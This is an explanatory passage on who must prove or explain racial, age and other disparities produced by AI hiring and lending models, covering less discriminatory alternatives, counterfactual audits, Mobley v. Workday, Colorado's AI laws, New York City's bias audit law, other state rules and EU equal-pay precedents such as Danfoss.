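Title VII requires the claimant to show an alternative, but the law hasn't always been clear on this. In Robinson v. Lorillard (1971), a federal appeals court required an employer to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. The Supreme Court shifted that burden to the claimant in passing four years later, in Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody, and Congress adopted that order of proof in 1991. Even so, Black et al. found later cases in which courts considered alternatives as part of the employer's justification. In Bradley v. Pizzaco (1993), a pizza company banned beards among its delivery drivers, although a skin condition that makes shaving difficult is more common among Black men. The company lost because it could easily have allowed a medical exception.

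The Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC plans to rescind, also tell employers to look for suitable alternatives when they validate a test.

For AI systems, Black et al. want the developer to carry out a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives. HUD gave the main argument against this in 2013, when it placed the burden of proving an alternative on claimants in housing cases so that neither side would have to prove a negative. That is a good objection to making developers prove that no alternative exists, but a weak one to making them search and keep records. The developer already has the data and the training program, so a few dozen more runs may cost little, while a claimant would have to build everything from scratch.

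Cen and colleagues offer claimants a partial way around this. They use small models to estimate the best accuracy attainable at each level of disparity, then extrapolate to a model as large as the developer's. The claimant would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data behind it. As few as seven small models might be enough. If the developer's model falls well short of the estimated best, a better one probably exists. So far they have tested the method only on synthetic data, and it relies on assumptions about how the groups differ. They don't know whether courts would accept it as proof, but suggest it could at least support a request for more access.

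The burden of proof also affects how people design statistical tests. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a test for alternatives when outcomes are known only for the people selected. The test starts from the hypothesis that no alternative exists and rejects that hypothesis only if the data are strong enough. With little data, the test will usually fail to reject it, and the developer would win without anyone having shown that its model was the best available.

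### What a counterfactual test can establish

A counterfactual test changes a sign of group membership and nothing else in the application. An auditor might submit the same CV under two names that employers associate with different ethnic groups. If the score changes, the name caused it, because the experience listed is the same. The auditor only needs to be able to submit applications and see the scores.

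If the score doesn't change, the auditor learns much less, because the model may ignore names but still penalise a postcode, a college or a career break. If the 12-point gap in the earlier screen comes entirely from postcodes, swapping names will have no effect and the impact ratio will stay at 0.60. A developer could use such a result to rebut a claim that its model reacts to names, but not to rebut the disparity.

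Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, extends the test to a list of proxies. The auditor gives each applicant the advantaged group's values for everything on the list, scores the application again and flags any decision that changes. On census data that stood in for hiring, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people the listed traits had harmed, compared with 6% when cases were chosen by group membership. The study counts people as harmed only if the same substitution changes their result, so these figures don't measure how many unfair decisions the method misses. Correcting the flagged decisions still left a disparity, because features on the "merit" list were correlated with group membership. The audit's result therefore depends heavily on who decides which features count as merit.

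Relman Colfax asked more narrowly whether any input to Upstart's model was a close proxy for a protected trait, meaning that the input's predictive value came solely or largely from its correlation with that trait. It found no good evidence of one but warned that a complex model can combine inputs into a proxy that testing each input separately would miss.

### The disclosure file

A developer can give these answers convincingly only if it has kept the evidence. The file of evidence described below is a proposal, but current law already requires parts of it, such as the selection rates in New York City's audits and the documentation of validity studies under the Uniform Guidelines.

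| Item | What the developer keeps | Which answer it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome data | Every score and decision, with the date, position, group and source of the group label | The measurement is wrong |
| Features | Every input, where it comes from and why the model uses it | A legitimate factor explains the gap |
| Training labels | What the model learned to predict, who assigned the labels and whose outcomes are missing | The model predicts something that matters |
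| Cut-offs | Each threshold, who set it and why, and the selection rates at nearby thresholds | The gap is justified; no workable alternative exists |
| Validation | The data, method and results, for each group and with margins of error | The model predicts something that matters |
| Alternatives tried | The accuracy and disparity of each candidate, and the reason for stopping the search | No workable alternative exists |
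| Change log | The date and content of each change, with a working copy of each version | All four, by tying the evidence to the version that made the decision |

The Upstart case shows why the change log matters. Upstart updated its model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, had finished testing an alternative to the old one, so the monitor could only recommend that Upstart apply the same methods to its current and future models. A company that changes its model every month could prevent any audit from being finished unless it keeps the old versions in working order.

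Developers have more reason to avoid the record of alternatives than any other item. A list of rejected models with smaller gaps could be a claimant's best evidence, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to search for alternatives. A rule could remove that incentive by treating the absence of a search as a failure to answer. A developer with good reasons for rejecting an alternative should benefit from the record. Goldman Sachs, for example, let some Apple Card applicants with little or no credit history offer their Apple purchase records for a second assessment. It ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its credit decisions more accurate. That conclusion would be useful in the record if the underlying figures were included.

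### Trade secrets and privacy

Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish all this. A competitor could copy a model from its features and training data, and the outcome data contains other applicants' personal details. But secrecy can block a valid claim. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the difficulty of examining proprietary algorithms through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, one of the central obstacles to accountability. Cen and colleagues describe how a claimant might ask for the training data and then for the model, and a judge might accept both times that disclosure would reveal trade secrets.

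Courts have options between requiring full publication and refusing disclosure. A protective order limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal judge restrict how a party reveals a trade secret, for example by allowing the other side's lawyers and experts to see it but not its business staff. Under supervised access, an expert runs agreed tests on the developer's own computers and takes away only the results. Supervised access also helps protect privacy, since the expert can work with records without names and report only totals for groups large enough to conceal individuals.

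An independent examiner goes further by testing the model for both sides. Upstart gave its monitor access to the model and the underlying data, and the monitor published four reports on its methods and findings, which is much more than most claimants see. But Upstart had agreed to the arrangement, and the monitor could not make the company adopt the alternative when the two disagreed about it.

How much access a developer must give should depend on the rebuttal it offers. Anyone can check selection rates from a table of outcomes without seeing the model, and a counterfactual test only requires submitting applications. Checking a search for alternatives requires at least a sample of the training data. If a developer relies on a validation study, the other side's expert needs the data behind it, and a developer that refuses to share any of that data should not be able to use the study as evidence.

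### When the developer cannot explain its own model

A developer may know every input to a large neural network and still be unable to say why it scored one applicant 61 and another 58. The developer can nevertheless validate the network and search for alternatives, because both tasks only require running and retraining models.

Finding the factor behind a gap is harder, but experiments can help. If the impact ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.85 when the developer retrains the model without postcodes, postcodes probably caused much of the gap. Simplified explanations deserve more suspicion. Barach's method, for instance, fits a simple linear formula to the model's scores and uses it to identify the responsible factors. The explanation is accurate for the formula, but the model may behave differently. A developer that offers such an explanation should show how closely the formula matches the model,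 especially near the cut-off.

It also matters whether the company itself, or only its employee, is unable to explain a decision. The Apple Card's customer service agent could not tell the entrepreneur why his wife had a lower credit limit, but the bank later identified the factors behind every decision the regulator asked about.

A developer that runs all these experiments and still cannot find the cause hasn't explained the gap, so it should not win on that ground. Yet a presumption of intent would be harder to defend than it was in Castaneda, because a developer that has opened its files and tested the obvious causes isn't hiding an answer. A court could reasonably decline to infer intent and still require proof that the model is valid and that a proper search found no better alternative. If the developer cannot explain the gap because it threw away its labels and old versions, the inference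 against it should be much stronger.

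## Whether the developer or the deployer must answer

In Hidalgo County, the commissioners who chose the grand jurors knew their reasons, so the Supreme Court could reasonably hold their silence against the State. When an employer buys a hiring model, no single organisation can fully explain a gap between groups. If an applicant asks about one, the developer and the employer can each truthfully reply that somebody else knows part of the reason.

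### Who can supply each answer

| Answer to the disparity | What the developer can supply | What the deployer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement is wrong | Scores, model versions and a record of what the tool did | Final decisions, and any group data the applicants gave |
| A legitimate factor explains the gap | Which inputs drive the scores | Whether the employer required that factor before the model scored anyone |
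| The model predicts something that matters | How the developer trained and tested it | What the job requires, and how the people hired performed |
| No workable alternative exists | The accuracy and disparity of other versions | The effect of other cut-offs, and the cost of reading more applications |

Neither the developer nor the deployer can complete most of these answers alone. A validation study, for example, may need the vendor's scores and the employer's sales figures. An employer can also change the result by raising its cut-off, or a vendor by updating its model, without the other noticing.

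### Mobley v. Workday

The main US case on this division is against a vendor alone. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells human-resources software, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and his CV lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. According to Proskauer's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), he alleged that he had applied for 80 to 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tool, and that every application had failed.

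The court dismissed this first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. His own experience did not show a broad disparity caused by a specific practice, and the court found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging (quoted in Proskauer, 2024).

One applicant's run of rejections is weak evidence of a group disparity. The plaintiffs now say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application independently had that chance, about four in 10,000 applicants who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But with so many applicants, thousands could have such a record by luck alone, even if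 each person's applications were independent, which they are not.

#### The 2024 ruling on agency

Mobley's amended complaint raised the question whether federal employment law covers a software vendor. Title VII and the corresponding laws on age and disability apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent of" an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent (Lin, 2024). An employer cannot escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring. If Workday's customers had let its tools reject applicants or move them forward, they had delegated that function to Workday.

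Mobley cited, among other examples, an application to the insurer Unum that he sent at 12:55 a.m. and that was rejected less than an hour later. Workday argued that it only supplied software. *Can AI Discriminate?* quotes Lin's reply that an "artificial distinction" between software and human decision-makers could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

Under her reasoning, if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and ignored the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the employer would have supplied the whole rule. Workday's tools allegedly did more than carry out the employer's criteria. Many hiring models fall between these cases, because the vendor supplies the score and the employer decides what to do with it.

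Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. She dismissed the claims that Workday intended to discriminate, and she rejected the theory that it was an employment agency. At this stage a judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true, and the claimant does not have to plead a prima facie case. In this court's view, therefore, a vendor can be an employer's agent under these laws, but Lin did not find that Workday was one.

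#### The age-discrimination collective

On 16 May 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other people who might join his age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defined the collective as people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Applicants met that last condition if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and had either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

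One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports a match such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin left the parties to work out which of these counted as a recommendation. Workday said another product only connected employers to AI features built by other companies. If so, the employer, the platform and an outside developer would each hold part of some explanations.

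Workday objected that its customers choose whether to turn on its AI features, and that any effect would vary between employers. Lin considered the recommendation system a single policy that the group could challenge together, even if it produced no disparity at some employers. She also refused to limit the group to qualified applicants, because qualification is not part of the prima facie case for disparate impact.

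Workday might still show that its customers' preferences caused any gap. Lin put off that question, noting that evidence about how the system worked could answer it for the whole group. The collective would exclude anyone screened only on criteria the employer had chosen. The standard at this stage is lenient, and certification only meant that people received notice and could join.

In March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law, HR Dive reports. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that they cannot, so the ruling may be vulnerable on appeal. Workday sought immediate review by the Ninth Circuit, but Lin refused to allow it, according to a July entry in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case listing.

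#### The missing data

An order of 29 May 2026 shows how a claimant can get stuck between developer and deployer. The plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. She refused because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand, and so did not "control" it under the federal discovery rules. CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes the contract she relied on, which gives the customer "all right, title and interest" in its content. Some of the customers had answered the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to get the data from Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

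A year earlier, Lin had thought Workday could probably reach the data it needed to notify people, since it hosts the data and its contracts make an exception for court orders. Beeler held that this exception was not enough to give Workday control. Her reading of the contracts may be right, but it works badly in practice, because the company that stores the records does not have to produce them and the plaintiffs have to pursue the employers one by one.

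Beeler also held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and the purpose was legal advice. She did not think Workday had waived the privilege by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet. The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire.

Maatman and his co-authors, writing for the law firm Duane Morris, advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction for this reason. The advice is sensible under the present rules, but it means the people affected by a disparity may never see the best evidence of it. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports Workday's statement that it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". Under a rule like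 Castaneda's, that assurance would do little to rebut a prima facie case without the test results, much like a jury commissioner's denial of discrimination. But nobody has yet made out a prima facie case against Workday, so it does not have to rebut anything.

#### The California claims

On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, including those of applicants who lived outside California. She held that it was enough for the plaintiffs to allege that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants and struck a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

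Workday argued that its liability as an agent should depend on whether its customers were liable. Lin disagreed, relying on the California Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under *Raines* an agent is liable for its own part in the regulated activity. A claimant may therefore be able to win against a vendor without first proving a case against each employer.

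#### What remains undecided

The plaintiffs asked Lin on 14 September 2026 to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the collective. It argues that a court could judge agency only job by job, because recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages.

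This last point could be very damaging to the plaintiffs, but it partly results from the dispute over access. In 2025, Lin had suggested using graduation years as a stand-in for age. The plaintiffs need applicants' records to do that, but Workday does not have to supply its customers' records.

Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and unanswered applications from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. These accounts can't show whether the feature caused the rejections, since nearly everyone who joined the lawsuit would report rejections either way. A better test would compare the age gap in selection rates at employers with the feature on and off, after adjusting for differences in jobs and applicants. If the gaps were similar, Workday would have a strong argument that something else caused them.

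Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far, the courts have decided which claims may proceed, who may receive notice and what evidence each side must hand over. No court has found that Workday's tools produce a disparity, that they discriminate unlawfully, or that Workday acted as its customers' agent.

Courts also have not decided how an agent should justify a disparity. For the race claim, the 1991 Act requires the respondent to prove business necessity. For the age claim, the defence is that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age, and the Supreme Court held in Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory (2008) that the employer must prove this. If Workday has to meet either burden, it will have to defend requirements for thousands of jobs that only its customers know well.

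### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's legislature has tried to divide responsibility in advance. Its first attempt, SB 24-205 of 2024, required both developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. If the attorney general sued, a developer that had met the law's documentation and reporting duties was rebuttably presumed to have used reasonable care.

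This presumption worked in the opposite direction from the one in Castaneda. It favored a developer that complied with the law's procedures, and the attorney general had to rebut it. A large disparity did not shift the burden of proof to the developer. The presumption rewarded developers for keeping records, but a developer with complete records and a badly chosen training label would have had the same presumption in its favor as one with a good model.

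Critics said the duties would stifle innovation, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. The new law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a pending legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might delay that date.

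#### What each party must disclose

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations. Developers must also give deployers instructions for monitoring and human review, notify them of material updates, and keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years.

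These duties would help an employer check whether it was using a model properly. They cover much less than the disclosure file a developer would need for a full rebuttal, since the law does not require selection rates by group, validation results or a search for alternatives, and it protects trade secrets.

Deployers must notify people that they use such a system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, they must also describe the system's role and explain how to request more information, including the names of the system and its developer. An applicant in Mobley's position would therefore more easily learn which vendor was involved, but would still not learn how other applicants fared.

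The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on these notices and on people's rights to correct data and ask for human review. The law applies to a system when it "materially influences" a decision, and the attorney general may also define that term in the rules, including by using presumptions. Such a presumption would settle whether the system played a part in a decision, but not whether the decision was discriminatory.

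Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company generally gets 60 days to fix it first, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

#### How the new law divides liability

The law gives individuals no new right to sue, but makes clear that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. A court must decide each one's share of the fault. A developer is liable only if its system materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

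Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000 and assigns 70% of the fault to the employer and 30% to the vendor. If each pays only its own share and the employer is bankrupt, she collects $30,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full sum from the vendor, which would then have to pursue the employer for its share. The new law does not create joint and several liability, but it preserves any that existing law allows.

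The law generally voids any contract term that would change this division by making one party cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts, although both may buy insurance. Complying with the disclosure duties is also no defence to a discrimination claim, so a developer's disclosures no longer give it a presumption in its favour.

The law does not specify who must prove each party's share of the fault. If the employer blames the vendor's model and the vendor blames the employer's cut-off, a court will have to rely on existing rules of evidence, and an applicant without access to either party's records could be unable to prove which of them is at fault.

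### Four ways to allocate the burden

Suppose a model scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The average score in both groups is 50, but group B's scores vary less, with a standard deviation of 8 points against 10 for group A. People with the same score do the job equally well whichever group they belong to. The developer recommends passing everyone above 50, which passes half of each group. One employer has time to read only about 100 applications, so it raises the cut-off to 65, which passes 67 people from group A and 30 from group B. The impact ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.45, and the gap in pass rates is 3.9 standard deviations.

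If the developer alone has the burden of persuasion, it could lose the case over the employer's decision. The developer can quickly show that its recommended cut-off produces no gap, but it cannot say why the employer chose 65 and may never have known about that choice. It would probably respond to that risk by locking the cut-off or restricting what customers can change. Some of these restrictions would be useful, because the developer could have worked out from the spread of scores that high cut-offs widen the gap. But the employer, which could end the gap at once, would have little reason to do so.

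If only the deployer must answer, the case works roughly as it does under Title VII when the applicant sues only the employer. This suits the example well. The employer can explain that it had room for about 100 people and wanted those likely to perform best. The applicant can reply that the employer could have drawn 100 names at random from the 1,000 who scored above 50, about 50 from each group, though their average score would have been lower. The employer knows how much the lower average matters for the job. If the gap between the groups had come from biased training labels instead, the employer would have to defend a model it could not inspect. A large company might obtain the evidence through its contract with the vendor, but a small one may have to take whatever the vendor offers.

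If the developer and the deployer both had to answer, the applicant would not need to know which of them caused the gap before she sued. Courts have done something similar in negligence cases. In Ybarra v. Spangard (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious and could not say who was responsible, the California Supreme Court called on the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain. Making both parties answer also gives each a reason to produce evidence against the other. But a developer with a fair model would have to defend itself in every dispute over a customer's cut-off, and under joint and several liability it might have to pay damages for the customer's choice.

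The burden could fall on whoever controls the disputed fact, so the developer would answer for the scores and the employer for the cut-off. This is closest to the reasoning in Castaneda, where the State had to supply what its commissioners knew. In the example, the developer could apply its recommended cut-off to the same 2,000 applicants and show that the gap disappears. The employer would then have to justify its cut-off of 65. No US statute sets out this procedure for AI systems.

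This approach has two weaknesses. First, the developer and deployer can draft their contracts so that neither seems to control anything, as the argument over Workday's data suggests. A court should therefore ask who can obtain the information in practice, rather than who formally owns it. Second, some gaps have more than one cause. At a cut-off of 65, for example, the ratio of 0.45 depends on both the employer's choice of cut-off and the narrower spread of group B's scores.

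The most workable rule is probably to make both the developer and the deployer answer at first, then release one if the evidence shows that the other's choice produced the gap. The developer in the example could leave the case after a single re-run, unless it knew what high cut-offs would do and did not warn its customers.

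## Existing laws that require bias audits or shift the burden

A law can make a company answer for a disparity only if it has a way of measuring the disparity and a consequence for leaving it unexplained. Most existing laws have only one of these. New York City's audit law requires employers to publish the results of bias audits but attaches no legal consequence to a bad result. European equality law requires employers to prove that they did not discriminate, but only after the claimant has found evidence suggesting that they did.

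### New York City's audit without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated employment decision tools. The audit must report selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's employer guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to the results.

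An employer with a low ratio might still be breaking federal, state or city discrimination law. The department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights, and a claimant could offer the published ratio as evidence.

The rules for the audit also limit what the ratio can prove. An employer may rely on combined data from many employers if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time, even if the jobs are of different types. Combined data can hide a gap at one employer or show a gap that no individual employer has, as in the earlier hiring examples. Auditors are not allowed to estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods, so applicants who don't state their race are left out of the ratios. The auditor can also exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

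Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's AI hiring law covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer whose recruiters give the score no more weight than the CV doesn't need an audit. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* describes proposed state laws that would remove this exception and let applicants sue developers and vendors as well as employers.

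### What the published audits contain

*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. The title refers to the problem that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law or means that the employer thinks the law doesn't apply.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, but no comparison by sex alone had a ratio that low.

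The 53% is less alarming given how many ratios each report contains. The 13 distinct reports in *Null Compliance* had 386 ratios, about 30 each, and 96% of these were above 0.8. If each of 30 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 71% of reports would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. A rule requiring an explanation for any such ratio would therefore apply to most reports, including some where the low ratio came from a handful of people.

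Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and the group of *x* other applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

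Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 270 of 1,000 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.90, and another 200 applicants did not state their group. If group A's rate stays at 30%, group B's ratio could be anywhere from 0.75, if all 200 belonged to group B and were rejected, to 1.31, if all 200 belonged to group B and were selected.

On these assumptions, 70% of the ratios in the audits could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the extremes are unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

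The city lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real results, and it sets no standard for that data. Test data appeared in 16% of the reports. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't show how the tool treats anyone. In another case, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

### How the city has enforced the law

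In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the city found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. When the staff tested the city's complaint line, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. All 32 companies had published audits, so neither review covered employers that hadn't.

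The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the city fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to look for violations before receiving complaints, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that non-compliance was widespread. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

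The city may be starting to enforce its law more strictly. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new research division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more and better audits, but employers still wouldn't have to explain the ratios.

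### California's rules on testing

California doesn't require a bias audit, but the lack of one can count against an employer. The state's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decisions since 1 October 2025. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) makes evidence of anti-bias testing, "or the lack of evidence", relevant to a discrimination claim and to any defence. A court can consider the quality, recency and scope of the testing, its results and the employer's response.

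Suppose two employers use the same screen with an impact ratio of 0.60. One tested it, found the gap, tried three other versions and recorded why each was worse. The other never tested it. The first employer's records could support its defence, while the applicant could use the second's lack of records against it. An employer that found the gap and did nothing might be in the worst position, since its response to the results also counts. The regulations don't specify how much weight a court should give this evidence, and they don't presume discrimination when an employer hasn't tested.

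The original draft of California's regulations would have made employers prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, according to *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025). The final version kept that language in only one section and dropped a proposal to make developers and sellers liable for aiding discrimination. A developer can still be liable as the employer's agent if it carries out a function such as screening on the employer's behalf.

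Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* quotes a lawyer who doubts there are enough credible outside auditors for employers to hire. New York's experience with random scores makes this a fair concern, though California lets employers do their own testing.

The record-keeping rules may help claimants more than the testing provision. Employers must keep data on each applicant's race, sex and national origin, and they must now keep these records and the automated system's data for four years instead of two. Applicants can decline to state their race, but a claimant who obtains the records should be able to calculate selection rates that cover many of them. California also defines a proxy as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected trait, regardless of intent. A postcode that a model learned to rely on could therefore count as a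 proxy, which it could not under the new federal lending rule.

In its 2019–20 session, the California Legislature considered a bill that would have required courts to presume that a hiring test did not discriminate if a validity study showed it was job related and it met certain other conditions. Colorado's first AI law later gave developers a similar presumption.

### New Jersey and Illinois

New Jersey shifts the burden without requiring an audit. Its disparate-impact rules took effect on 15 December 2025 and, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025), mostly restate a three-step procedure that the state's courts already used. The order of proof is much like Title VII's, and the employer must show that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.

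Ogletree Deakins explains that an employer in New Jersey needs empirical evidence to justify its practice, so an engineer's unsupported statement that the model measures experience shouldn't be enough. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor notes that a user may be liable for a tool it did not build, even if it took reasonable steps to prevent the disparity. That gives employers a strong reason to demand evidence from vendors, but applicants still have to find the disparity themselves.

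Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026. The amendment bars employers from using AI that "has the effect of" subjecting workers to discrimination in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. The amendment covers unintended effects, but it doesn't require audits, set a threshold for disparities or assign the burden of proof. A claimant would have to rely on the state's general discrimination law for the threshold and the burden.

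### Danfoss and the opaque pay system

The closest of these precedents to Castaneda is a 1989 European Court of Justice decision about Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer. Danfoss paid everyone in the same pay grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and length of service. Workers knew their total pay but not which criteria had raised it or how the company had applied them, so a woman who earned less than a man in the same grade could not find out why.

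Their union had already lost a case on behalf of two women because the Danish arbitration board thought the union's pay comparison covered too few workers. The union returned with figures for 157 workers between 1982 and 1986, which showed that men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The board then asked the European Court which side had to prove what.

The Court held that when a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of workers, the employer must prove that its pay practice is not discriminatory. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, workers would have no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay. To meet this burden, the employer would have to show how it applied its criteria, which would make the system transparent.

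The Court treated the employer's possible explanations differently. If "flexibility" meant the quality of someone's work, the Court thought a pattern of lower supplements for women could only mean that the employer had misapplied the criterion, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. If it meant willingness to work varying hours or in different places, the employer could justify it, like training, by showing that it mattered for the particular job. Length of service needed no special justification because it usually brings experience. In Cadman (2006), the Court added that an employer must justify even length of service if a worker raises serious doubts about whether it improves performance in the job.

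Unlike Blackmun in Castaneda, the Court did no calculation to rule out chance. Whether a 6.85% gap among 157 workers is statistically significant depends on how much their pay varied. With about as many women as men, the gap would be about 2.9 standard errors if the standard deviation of pay within each sex was 15% of the average, and about 1.7 if it was 25%. In Enderby (1993), the Court told national judges to check that statistics cover enough people and don't reflect chance or short-term effects.

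An employer with an opaque hiring model is in much the same position as Danfoss. It can tell applicants that the model considers experience and skills, just as Danfoss could name its three criteria, but outsiders still cannot work out why one group does worse. The Danfoss ruling also avoids two difficulties with Castaneda, because it concerned a private employer and required that employer to disprove discrimination whether or not anyone had intended it. But the union had wage figures for 157 people, while a rejected applicant usually knows only her own result. The workers in Danfoss were also in the same grade, which made it easier to assume that they should earn about the same. Job applicants may differ much more in their qualifications.

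### The rule in the equality directives

The EU later wrote this approach into legislation, first for sex discrimination in 1997 and then for race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation in 2000. The directives require each member state to provide in its own law that, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume direct or indirect discrimination, it is "for the respondent to prove that there has been no breach". This shifts the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production. The rule doesn't apply in criminal cases, and member states need not apply it where the court itself investigates the facts.

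A claimant can use this rule whether or not the system is opaque, and does not need any particular kind of statistic. The directives allow national law to accept statistical evidence of indirect discrimination but set no threshold like the four-fifths rule. An employer can defend a disparity by showing that the practice pursues a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a similar test under the European Convention on Human Rights and warns that such open-ended standards are hard to apply. A developer couldn't tell in advance whether a ratio of 0.85 would shift the burden, or how much larger a gap it could accept to preserve accuracy.

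### When the employer gives no information

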